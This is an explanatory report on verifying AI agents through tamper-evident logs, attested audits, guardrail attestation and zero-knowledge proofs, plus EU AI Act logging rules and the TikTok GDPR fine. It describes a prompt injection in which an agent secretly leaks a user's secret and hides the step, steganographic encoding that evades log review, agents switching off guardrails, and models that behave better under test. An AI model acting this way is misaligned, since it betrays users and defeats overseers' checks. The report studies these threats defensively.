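Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third, unapproved email and does not log it. The log is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can establish that every email had approval. Signatures or hashes do not help, because they would be identical too.

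In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the software that drives a coding agent so that it falsified its own record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The record's hash chain still verified in all 28 cases. The researchers also found omissions they had not caused in SWE-agent, a widely used program, which lost some of the model's requests in 19 of 28 runs.

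As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second record, written by software that the agent cannot control. Their software logged the messages between the agent's software and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsifications. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

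*HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering the events on each channel an agent uses so that a missing event leaves a gap, but this works only on channels that somebody monitors. CORDE's numbers do not reveal omissions, because the ledger assigns a number only when a declaration arrives. CORDE instead tries to make the logged route the only way for the agent to send anything out, so the log's completeness depends on the code analysis and on the components that the analysis does not inspect.

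| Problem | Hash chain that the operator keeps | Merkle tree log with witnesses | CORDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Detects a partial edit but not a complete rewrite | Detects it | Detects it |
| Rollback | Does not detect it | Limits it through dated signatures | Detects it through the fresh signed reply |
| Split view | Does not detect it | Detects it if enough witnesses are honest | Detects it through the ledger's fixed key |
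| Incompleteness | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Prevents it if the software has no other way to send data |

### What the tests measured

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE with AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, on one Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The agent attempted 723 tasks with CORDE and the same tasks in a TEE without declarations.

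The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and a task needed 18.5 of them on average.

The percentage is so low partly because the model was slow. It took about eight seconds for each outside request, so 43 milliseconds made little difference. If a faster model took one second, the declarations would add about 4%. That delay would still be small for most uses, although a ledger farther from the AI service would add more.

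The agent completed only 96 of the tasks, or 13%. It made the same requests and gave the same answers without CORDE, so CORDE did not cause the low completion rate. A more capable agent might make more or longer requests, so these averages may not apply to it.

In a separate test, the ledger committed about 880 declarations a second. At the rate the agent produced them, that would support roughly 7,300 simultaneous tasks. An operator with more customers could give each customer a separate ledger, because a user only needs a complete view of their own records.

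The best evidence that the log was complete came from outside the TEE. The simulated services ran on another machine, where the researchers recorded the requests that arrived. All 13,402 requests matched a declaration one-to-one, including their details. Zhao and Dai and colleagues call for this kind of independent second record. The match shows that the agent did not skip the log when it used these services, but the record could not have revealed data that left by another route, such as a connection to a different machine.

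The researchers also tried to make the system fail. When they stopped the ledger from committing a declaration, the agent did not send the request. The software that checks retrieved records rejected altered records, missing records, old replies and records from the wrong ledger.

They say these tests are not a formal security proof. In related work, Angel and colleagues proved the safety of the core of their ledger with a program verifier, and Howard and colleagues used formal methods to check how their servers agree on a history. Nobody has formally verified the complete path from a doctor's question to a CORDE record.

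### A leak that CORDE logged but did not stop

The paper's main demonstration is a leak. A user gives the agent a secret reference number and asks it not to send the number to any outside service. The user later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains an instruction to open a "verification" address with the secret number in it and not to mention this step. The agent obeys, then replies only that the café is open from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

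Attestation could not have prevented this, because a TEE will faithfully run an agent that a prompt injection has corrupted, as Otsuka and colleagues note. But CORDE recorded the request before it left, so the user could later find the secret number in the log.

The record could have been more helpful. The recipient field contained only a code for an outside party, and the suspicious address appeared in the content. The stated reason was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would be true of almost any request the agent makes. CORDE requires a reason but cannot check whether it is a good one.

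The log did make it possible to investigate without exposing the secret further. The user sent the operator a summary with the number removed. A second agent inside the TEE then read the saved conversation and wrote a short report that traced the instruction to the web page. CORDE declared the report before the operator received it. The report left out the secret, but only because the model followed an instruction to remove it. If the model had left the secret in, CORDE would have logged it and sent it to the operator.

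Such a log gives the hospital useful evidence of whether data goes only to permitted recipients, as promised, but enforcing that promise would still require a list of permitted addresses.

### What the log cannot show

The user in the demonstration read the log, but most people probably would not, especially after a normal-looking answer. If a hospital's 200 doctors each gave the agent ten tasks a day, and each task needed as many requests as in the AppWorld test, the log would grow by about 37,000 records a day. The hospital could have a program search the log for patients' names and numbers and pass suspicious records to a person.

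People also miss things when they do read such records. Dai and colleagues asked groups of three people whether somebody had altered the record of an agent's run. By majority vote, the groups recognised 37% of the altered records. The researchers had made the changes hard to notice, and a leaked name is easier to look for, but the result is a reason not to rely on readers alone.

Even a careful reader of the log would miss some leaks. Suppose an operator trained its model to choose among 16 equally natural wordings for each search, depending on the data the operator wanted to extract. Each search would then carry 4 bits of hidden information (log₂ 16). A nine-digit patient number contains about 30 bits, so eight ordinary-looking searches could reveal it to the operator if it later received the queries. The code analysis would find nothing, because the encoding would be in the model rather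 than the code. Shiina and colleagues assume that operators avoid hidden encodings because the evidence stays in the log, but that is a weak deterrent if nobody can recognise the evidence.

The server that runs the model also has to keep users' data separate. CORDE labels the model's output with the identity of whoever made the request. If a fault mixed one doctor's notes into another doctor's answer, a later leak of those notes would appear in the wrong doctor's log. The researchers use settings that reduce this risk, but they assume the server works correctly.

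An attacker who can read the AI service's protected memory could steal data without sending a request, so the log would not show the leak. CORDE assumes that the hardware prevents this, so the usual doubts about physical attacks apply. It also does not cover leaks through timing.

CORDE's log, like any log this detailed, conflicts with the promise to keep nothing. Its records are encrypted, but deleting an old one would leave a gap and make the hospital's check fail. *aiAuthZ* partly solves this by building its chain from hashes of the entries' content instead of the content itself, so an operator can erase the text and still prove that the event took place. But if the text is a short search query, somebody might be able to guess it from the hash.

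CORDE also doesn't protect data once it reaches the recipient. The hospital can prove that the agent declared "amoxicillin rash adult" for the search company, but it can't prove how long the company keeps the query or who else sees it.

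## Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail: checking a model that stays secret

CORDE's log lets a hospital see what an agent has sent out, but a health regulator may want to know beforehand how readily a model gives patients' details to the wrong person. Suppose the regulator hires an auditor to test the hospital's assistant with 500 questions from invented callers who have no right to see a patient's file. The software company won't hand over the model, because anyone with a copy of its weights could run it without paying, and the auditor won't hand over the questions, because the company could train the model on them.

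Sending the questions through the company's ordinary service would reveal them to the company, which could then answer with a model prepared for the test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one in service. Confidential reviews like those Meta commissioned for WhatsApp have the same limitation.

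### Running a secret test on a secret model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the test in a TEE that neither side can look into. In the hospital's case, this would work as follows.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. A TEE starts from a public software image. The company and the auditor each attest it and receive its public key.
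3. The company encrypts its model to that key, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The TEE decrypts both and hashes them. It then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the TEE.
5. The test code produces a single overall score. The TEE signs a statement containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.

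Limiting the output to one score protects the model from a dishonest auditor. A percentage with one decimal place can take 1,001 values, so it carries about 10 bits of information, while the model in the researchers' prototype takes up about 32 billion bits. The questions need a further safeguard, because a company that could resubmit slightly different models without limit would gradually learn what raised the score. The auditor should limit the number of attempts or change the questions.

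The public can confirm that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on a test with a certain hash, but it cannot read the test, so it has to trust the regulator's judgement that the questions were good. If the assistant passes all 500 questions, its true failure rate on such questions could still be about 0.6%, since a model that failed that often would have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.994⁵⁰⁰). The TEE hides the questions from the company but not from the model, which might behave better than usual if it recognised the test.

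### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it by storing each weight in 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising news articles and responding to toxic messages. It answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly. The same compressed model got 52.6% outside the enclave, so the enclave made little difference to this score.

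The paper's summary gives the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary inference on a CPU (a computer's main processor) and 21.7 times that of inference on a GPU. The researchers' own prices show that the second figure is misleading.

| | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU with enclave | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| CPU without enclave | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
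| GPU without enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour, because part of the machine has to stay outside the enclave. The model also ran about 10% slower, which brings the total increase in cost to a factor of 2.2. The factor of 21.7 compares the CPU without the enclave to the GPU. The GPU costs nearly five times as much per hour but works about a hundred times as fast. Running the model in the enclave therefore costs about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU, mostly because it uses a CPU.

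This overhead hardly matters for an audit, where a million-token test would cost $58 instead of $1.20. But linking the audit to the service means answering every user from inside a TEE. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 128-token answer takes more than a minute, so a company would need GPUs that support TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues expect those GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, which now looks pessimistic given OpenPcc's much smaller slowdown.

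### Linking the audited model to the one in use

The design makes this link in a further stage, when the company puts its model into service. A new TEE downloads the audit's signed statement from the log and includes it in its own attestation. The company then loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. A user's device checks the attestation before sending a prompt, and each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the prompt, the model and the score. A patient who received a harmful answer could take that statement to the regulator as evidence that the audited model produced the answer.

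Each session gets a new enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage, which also supports the promise to keep nothing.

The link protects only users whose software requires it. The company could run the audited model for customers who check the attestation and a cheaper one for everyone else. A regulator would therefore have to require attestation for the whole service and ensure that ordinary apps are built to connect only with it.

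The link also has to cover the model's instructions and tools, not just its weights. In the prototype's toxicity test, the model's standing instructions were to be a helpful assistant and respond to the user. The hospital's assistant would have much longer instructions, as well as tools for searching records and sending letters. A model whose weights passed the audit could still leak files because of a badly written instruction. The company would have to audit the instructions, the tools and their settings, include them in the measurement of the live service, and repeat the audit whenever it changed them.

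Compression causes another difficulty. A TEE can compress a model and sign a statement linking the compressed version's hash to the original's. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could then serve the full model and offer the compressed version's score as a valid approximation. But in their own tests, the full model got 58.9% of the knowledge questions right, 7.5 points more than the compressed one in the enclave, although a difference in how much text each could take in also contributed. A dishonest company might even train a model that behaves well only when compressed. For a safety test, the regulator should insist on testing the version that users get.

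All this evidence depends on Amazon. The researchers suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that members of the public can choose which attestation to believe. Like Apple's second root of trust, that would make forgery harder. But the company and the auditor would have to load their secrets into every TEE, and a flaw in any of them could leak the model.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

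Developers change their agents often, and repeating an audit each time would be slow. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes attesting only the guardrail, the filter that checks what an agent says and does. The agent stays secret and can change at any time.

The TEE first loads and measures an open-source program that contains the filter. The developer then loads the agent, which stays secret, into this program. The program sits between the agent and the outside world and can check the agent's tool requests and messages. With each answer, the TEE can sign a statement containing the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. The user compares the measurement with that of the published program and recomputes the hash.

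The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, running as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. They changed the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the user's check caught every change.

Generating answers and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer with a TEE than without one. The paper gives an average of 34%, although a simple average of its four measurements is 30%. Signing a statement added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small machine that would have been enough without a TEE, but it still cost less than $5 a day.

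The filters were much less impressive. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe text in the test, and 41% of the text it flagged as unsafe was actually safe. The signed statement would have been equally valid for the 46% of unsafe text that the filter missed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against treating or advertising their proof as proof of safety.

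A malicious developer can make the filter perform even worse. Because the filter's code is public, the developer can test the agent against a private copy until its misleading answers get through. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also switch the filter off, and the measurement would not change because the developer loads the agent after the measurement is taken. The researchers propose letting developers add only text instructions, not executable code. That would greatly limit what developers could build, but without some such restriction the proof is weak against the developers it is meant to constrain.

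In the prototype, Llama Guard ran outside the TEE. The measured program sent the text to a provider through OpenRouter and acted on the reply, so the attestation showed that the program had requested a verdict, but not which model gave it. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, also ran outside the TEE, so users' messages went to several outside companies. The system is not designed to hide those messages from the developer either. It does give users some evidence about who receives their data, because the public code specifies every outside service that the program may call.

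### An attested rule for patient records

The hospital could use the same method for its list of permitted records. Suppose the measured program blocks any query for a patient number that is not on the list. The model then queries the database for all blood tests from ward 4. This query contains no patient number, so the program allows it, and the hospital receives valid proof that the rule ran.

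A better rule would allow only requests for a single record, identified by a number on the list. An auditor could read such a rule in a few minutes and test it thoroughly, but couldn't do the same for an AI filter that judges whether a request looks suspicious. If a filter caught 54% of forbidden requests, the same share of unsafe text that Llama Guard caught, and each attempt were independent, an attacker with three attempts would get at least one through about 84% of the time (1 − 0.54³).

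Patients arrive and leave every day, so the list cannot be part of a fixed measurement. The measured program could contain the hospital's public key and accept only lists that the hospital has signed. Each list would need an expiry date so that the operator could not reuse an old one. The attestation would still cover only requests that pass through this program. A nightly reporting job with its own database password, for example, could read every file without affecting the proof.

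### Checking an AI-assisted grant decision

Public agencies face a similar conflict. In Bicakci's proposal for grant evaluation, the agency keeps its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to please the model. An applicant who loses may suspect that the agency used the wrong rules or left out part of the application. For each application, the system produces a signed and dated bundle containing the model's evaluation and hashes of:

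- the file as the applicant submitted it
- the cleaned text, after software has removed hidden text and other invisible content
- the complete input to the model, made up of the agency's instructions, the scoring rules and the cleaned text
- the evaluation itself.

The TEE computes the last two hashes and signs the bundle, so any later change to the score is detectable. A human panel reads the evaluation and makes the decision. An appeals body can later compare the bundle with the agency's reference manifest, a signed document listing the hashes of the approved model, rules and software. The agency publishes the manifest in a transparency log when it adopts the policy, so it cannot secretly change the rules after an appeal.

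The hash of the complete input is useful evidence of what the model read. If the appeals body has the instructions, the scoring rules and the cleaned text, it can combine them and compute the hash itself. A match shows that the prompt contained nothing else, such as a note about the applicant's earlier rejections. This works because the model gets all its material in one prompt. If the model could search a database, the evidence would also have to include a hash of everything the model retrieved.

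The weakest step is the cleaning, which happens outside the TEE. If the agency dropped a paragraph during cleaning, the bundle would contain a correct hash of the shortened text, so the agency would not need to break the hash function or tamper with the log, as Bicakci argues it would. To detect the omission, someone would have to run the approved cleaning software on the original file and check the result against the hash in the bundle. If the agency published that software, applicants could run this check themselves without learning anything about the model or the scoring rules.

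Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest in letting the agency maintain its own manifest, and prefers an independent body, such as a regulator. Independence seems essential, because an agency that approves its own rules can prove only that it followed them. Nobody has yet built the system or measured its cost.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. It can then prove that this model produced a given answer, and the verifier doesn't have to trust a chipmaker.

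Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, gives a simple illustration. Suppose a server multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, and returns the result C:

```
A = 1 2      B = 5 6      C = 19 22
    3 4          7 8          43 50
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and treats them as a column *r*. Multiplying B by *r* gives 17 and 23, and multiplying A by that column gives 63 and 143. Multiplying C by *r* also gives 63 and 143, so the result passes. If the server had returned 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145. For tables with 8,000 rows and columns, computing the full product takes 512 billion multiplications, while the check takes 192 million. A wrong result is very unlikely to pass if the server cannot predict the random numbers.

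In this example, the verifier sees all the tables. A zero-knowledge proof uses related but more complicated checks on data that the company has committed to and keeps hidden. Producing the proof takes the most computation.

In April 2026, Bicakci considered such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two research teams had proved computations by models of that size and larger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one system, FlashProve, built with researchers from universities and the company StarkWare. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the other. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of an earlier system, zkLLM, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports measurements of another, DeepProve, on ordinary processors.

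| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds |

The last figure follows from FlashProve's speed of about 111 tokens a second on one H100. Each of its proofs is nearly 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. According to Pogorelec, proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That is too much for every chat message but practical for occasional checks.

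FlashProve keeps the weights secret, as the software company would require. By default, a proof covers only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve does not check the random choices models normally make between likely words, and that it accepts a reply somebody has cut short.

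Sable proves every token, including the random choices and the point where the answer stops. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. A grant agency could use such a model to evaluate applications. At Sable's speed, proving the evaluation of 5,000 applications of 16,384 tokens each would take one GPU about 23 days and cost roughly $1,400. The proofs could also leak the agency's scoring rules, so the agency would have to keep them from everyone except the appeals body.

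Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, because floating-point rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. This changes the model slightly. Sable's integer version chooses the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of cases. The company has to serve the integer version to its users for the proof to apply to the model they use.

#### Checking a sample of the work

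Some researchers avoid this problem by checking only parts of the ordinary computation. The sampling method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights, so it does not suit a secret model.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with a TEE to keep the weights hidden. The provider runs the model on ordinary chips, divides its layers into blocks and gives the client hashes of the data that passed between them. The client later picks blocks at random, and a TEE recomputes them. If a provider falsifies one of 20 blocks in every answer and the client checks one block in each of 60 answers, the chance of catching the provider is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

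This method links a committed model to a live service with little overhead, but it makes the privacy promises harder to keep. The prompts are readable on ordinary chips, and the provider has to store the data passed between blocks in case the client asks for a check. Like the KV cache, that data could reveal the prompts.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs of random samples of the work and lets the provider keep its normal arithmetic. If half the work is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But at the default setting, the guarantee does not cover a provider that skips slightly less than half. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as substituting a smaller model, affect much more than half of the work. The method is still slow. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

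#### Other copies of the prompt

None of these proofs shows that a prompt stayed private. Song's proof establishes that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine performed it. A provider could answer the doctor's question on a server that saves every prompt, then produce a valid proof from the saved data. Its staff could read the prompt and send it to anyone. The proof may require the provider to keep data for longer, since FlashProve-Next records intermediate results while the model answers and generates the proof afterwards.

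A proof can help check the promise about permitted sources if the verifier knows everything that should be in the model's input. But Song does not cover whether outside tools return the correct data. If the records database sends the wrong patient's file, the proof can still show that the model processed that file correctly.

A company could run both the model and the software that generates the proof inside a TEE, which would protect the prompt while the proof identified the model. Someone who stole an attestation key could still read prompts sent to a fake server, but could not pass off a different model's answers as the audited model's.

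## The EU AI Act and the TikTok decision: what regulators can demand

An attested audit needs the operator's cooperation, and a company that expects a bad result can refuse unless a regulator is able to compel it, which may be possible. In the European Union, the most relevant laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost all handling of personal data. Both give authorities strong powers to demand information. But neither explicitly requires attestation or a tamper-evident log, so the reliability of the answers depends on the company's honesty and its knowledge of its own systems. For example, during an inquiry that lasted more than three years, TikTok gave the Irish data protection authority wrong information about where it stored Europeans' data.

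### Which systems must keep logs

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices.

The hospital's assistant might not qualify as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes software used only for user assistance or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. An assistant that finds records and drafts letters may or may not meet that definition, but one that recommended drug doses would be much more likely to. Apple's and WhatsApp's summaries of private messages are probably not high-risk.

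If the assistant does qualify, the Act would treat the software company as its "provider" and the hospital as its "deployer". According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or major changes to the system, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor it. The article does not explicitly require the log to list every patient record the model read or every recipient of a letter.

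The article is more specific about remote biometric identification. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If the police search for 100 faces and three match, the minimum log includes those three faces but not the other 97. This protects the privacy of the 97, but the log might not reveal an officer who searched for a former partner and found nothing. Of everything the article requires, the record of which database was searched comes closest to a check on the promise about permitted sources.

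Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has the same wording for deployers. In the hospital's case, the software company might control the assistant's log, and the supplier of the underlying model might control another. The hospital might control neither and so have nothing to keep. It should ask for its own copy of the logs in the contract.

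The amended Article 25 gives the software company some help in getting evidence from its suppliers. It requires the company to agree with them in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. The company could use that agreement to ask for logs, or for attestation if it can show that attestation is needed.

A company can keep six months of logs without breaking a promise to store no prompts, because the Act requires a record of events, not of everything users type. Finding the logs may be the harder problem in practice. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most medium-sized companies have policies on keeping logs, but they often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve the records.

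### No explicit duty to make logs tamper-evident

Articles 12, 19, 26 and 74, which cover logging and authorities' access, do not mention tamper evidence or attestation, and the 2026 amendments did not add either. An ordinary file that the operator's administrators can edit could therefore meet the logging rule. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but it mainly concerns attacks by outsiders rather than an operator rewriting its own log.

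The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, and a company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. The amending regulation lists the late arrival of these standards as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. A standard could still require tamper-evident logs, and it seems a better place for that requirement than the Act, because technical methods change faster than laws.

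Such a standard would have to require more than a hash chain that only the operator keeps. For example, the operator could send the regulator the log's latest hash once a day, so that the regulator could detect changes to older entries. At 32 bytes a day, a year of hashes for each system would take up less than 12 kilobytes. The regulator would learn nothing about patients from the hashes, as long as the log contained enough unpredictable data to prevent guessing. The hashes would not reveal events that were never logged, such as the file accesses missing from Microsoft Copilot's log.

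### Access to documents, source code and premises

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives national authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test it. Those data sets do not show which patient records the model can reach once it is in service. To determine that, an authority would need the system's logs, which it can request under Article 21, and its current access settings.

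An authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons and meets both of the following conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted tests and audits based on the company's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

These conditions protect trade secrets, but they are poorly suited to attestation, because a regulator needs the code, or at least the finished program, to interpret a measurement. The Act also doesn't require providers to delete every prompt, so a regulator that wanted the code only to test a promise to do so might fail the first condition.

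Article 74 also applies the EU's general rules on product inspections to AI systems, and these powers may be more useful. Authorities can inspect without warning and obtain products under a cover identity to examine them. Article 74 allows them to use both powers remotely. An inspector could therefore open an account as an ordinary customer and check what the customer's software receives, which prevents the operator from preparing a special server for the inspection.

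The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only supervisor for some systems. It covers most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, it would supervise a model developer's own chatbot, but not the hospital's assistant if the software company built it on somebody else's model.

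The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act let the AI Office order access to a system, demand explanations, copy records, seal premises and appoint outside auditors. It can fine a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for incorrect or misleading answers, even if the company replied voluntarily. Smaller companies face lower limits. During an investigation, the Office can also make a company's commitments legally binding, and it can reopen the case if the information it relied on was wrong. The commitments must concern compliance with the Act, so some privacy promises could not be made binding this way.

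The AI Office can also order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order could override a promise to keep nothing, as the court did when it made OpenAI preserve deleted chats. A service that never stores prompts would have none to hand over at first, but the order might require it to start storing them.

Inspectors can enter only premises within the EU, but many AI services run partly on servers elsewhere. Remote attestation would be especially useful for those servers, because an inspector in Brussels can check a signed report from Singapore as easily as one from Dublin.

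### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them.

| Systems | Date from which the logging rules apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

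Other systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Further copies of the same model are also exempt, so a company could keep selling an unchanged system without meeting the logging rules. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where some product rules already provide equal protection, and it may relax the Act's requirements in those areas, including those on logging.

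Article 74 is not postponed, but an authority can demand source code only to check compliance with the high-risk requirements, so this power will have little practical use until December 2027.

### The GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance

The GDPR already applies to personal data in AI services, whether or not the services are high-risk. Its requirements are closer than the AI Act's to the promises made to the hospital. It limits how long a company may keep personal data, requires protection against unauthorised access, and restricts transfers to other countries.

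Article 5(2) also requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles. This puts the burden of proof on the company but does not prescribe a form of proof. Contracts, written policies and audit reports can all count. The Irish decision on TikTok shows how this works in practice, although it concerns a social media platform's data and not a language model.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) supervises TikTok on behalf of the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Events unfolded as follows:

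- **September 2021:** The Irish regulator opened its inquiry, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025). TikTok told the inquiry that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. Staff in China could reach the data remotely, on servers in Singapore and the United States.
- **February 2025:** TikTok discovered that it had in fact stored a limited amount of European data in China. On 21 February, the regulator sent its draft decision to the other European authorities.
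- **April 2025:** TikTok told the regulator about the discovery and said that its earlier evidence had been inaccurate. It also said that it had deleted the data.
- **2 May 2025:** The regulator announced fines of €530 million. It gave TikTok six months to comply, after which it would have to suspend its transfers to China.
- **July 2025:** The regulator opened a second inquiry, into the storage in China.

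The larger fine, €485 million, was for the remote access, and neither fine was for the wrong evidence. European law allowed these transfers only if Europeans' data had essentially the same protection in China as at home, and the regulator found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" this. TikTok argued that the Chinese laws in question did not apply to remote access, but its own assessment had identified Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage and terrorism, that differed materially from EU standards.

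The other €45 million was for failing to tell users who could receive their data. Until December 2022, TikTok's privacy policy did not name China or explain that staff there could reach data stored elsewhere. This information matters as much for an AI service as for a video app.

TikTok disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal in full (The Irish Post, *Irish data protection watchdog fines TikTok €530m*). It also warned of far-reaching effects on other companies (The Irish Times, *TikTok fined 530m by Irish data protection watchdog*, 2025). The warning is reasonable, since many companies let engineers abroad work on European data. Before this case, a company might have assumed that regulators cared mainly about where the servers were.

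The announcement doesn't suggest that TikTok knew its evidence was wrong when it submitted it. The company found and reported the error, although this took about two months. That makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on written answers, because a company can answer honestly and still be wrong about its own data.

### What could have found the data earlier

The claim that there was no European data on servers in China is as hard to prove as deletion. The most direct test would have been to plant invented European accounts, each with a unique string of text, and then search the Chinese servers for those strings. Suppose the data of one account in a thousand had reached China at random. With *n* planted accounts, the chance of finding at least one is

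1 − 0.999^*n*

That chance is about 63% with 1,000 planted accounts and 95% with 3,000. The real data might have come from one feature or country, so the planted accounts would have to resemble many kinds of user. Somebody would also have to search every server, including forgotten ones. TikTok could have done this itself at any time, but an Irish inspector would have had great difficulty searching servers in China.

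Logs kept where the data was stored might also have helped, because they could show each time a person or program in China opened European data and how much they took. If an engineer normally views a few dozen records a day and one account downloads two million, somebody should ask where those records went. But copying a small amount of data can look the same as ordinary viewing, and the logs would not show where the data went after it left. Sending all outgoing data through a single exit that blocks every destination not on an approved list would have prevented more.

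A tamper-evident log would probably have added little, because nothing in the announcement suggests that anybody altered a record. TikTok's account of its systems was wrong from the start, and a hash could only have shown whether that account was later changed.

Attestation would not have found the data either. A regulator can request a report only from a machine it knows about, and the report shows which software is running, not which country the machine is in. TEEs might have prevented the problem if TikTok had encrypted all European data and released the keys only to approved software on listed machines. Stray copies of the encrypted files would then have been unreadable. But TikTok's staff in China needed to see some of the data, and people who can view a record can usually save a copy of it.

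### The tools that AI companies offer now

In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examines which checks a regulator could require of AI services today. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI while people are using it, based mainly on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by 22 May 2026. Fifteen received the top rating, "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider already sells something similar. The results for the seven verification mechanisms are less encouraging.

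| Verification mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting that a model runs in a TEE | Near-term | Not offered through the model services studied |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires R&D | Too slow for large models |
| A signed certificate for each answer | Requires R&D | No commercial product |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | Currently deployable | Outsiders cannot verify where they came from |
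| Reports of model evaluations | Currently deployable | Readers have to trust whoever wrote the report |
| Records of retrieved documents | Currently deployable | Not tamper-evident |
| Readable model reasoning | Currently deployable | May not reflect how the model reached its answer |

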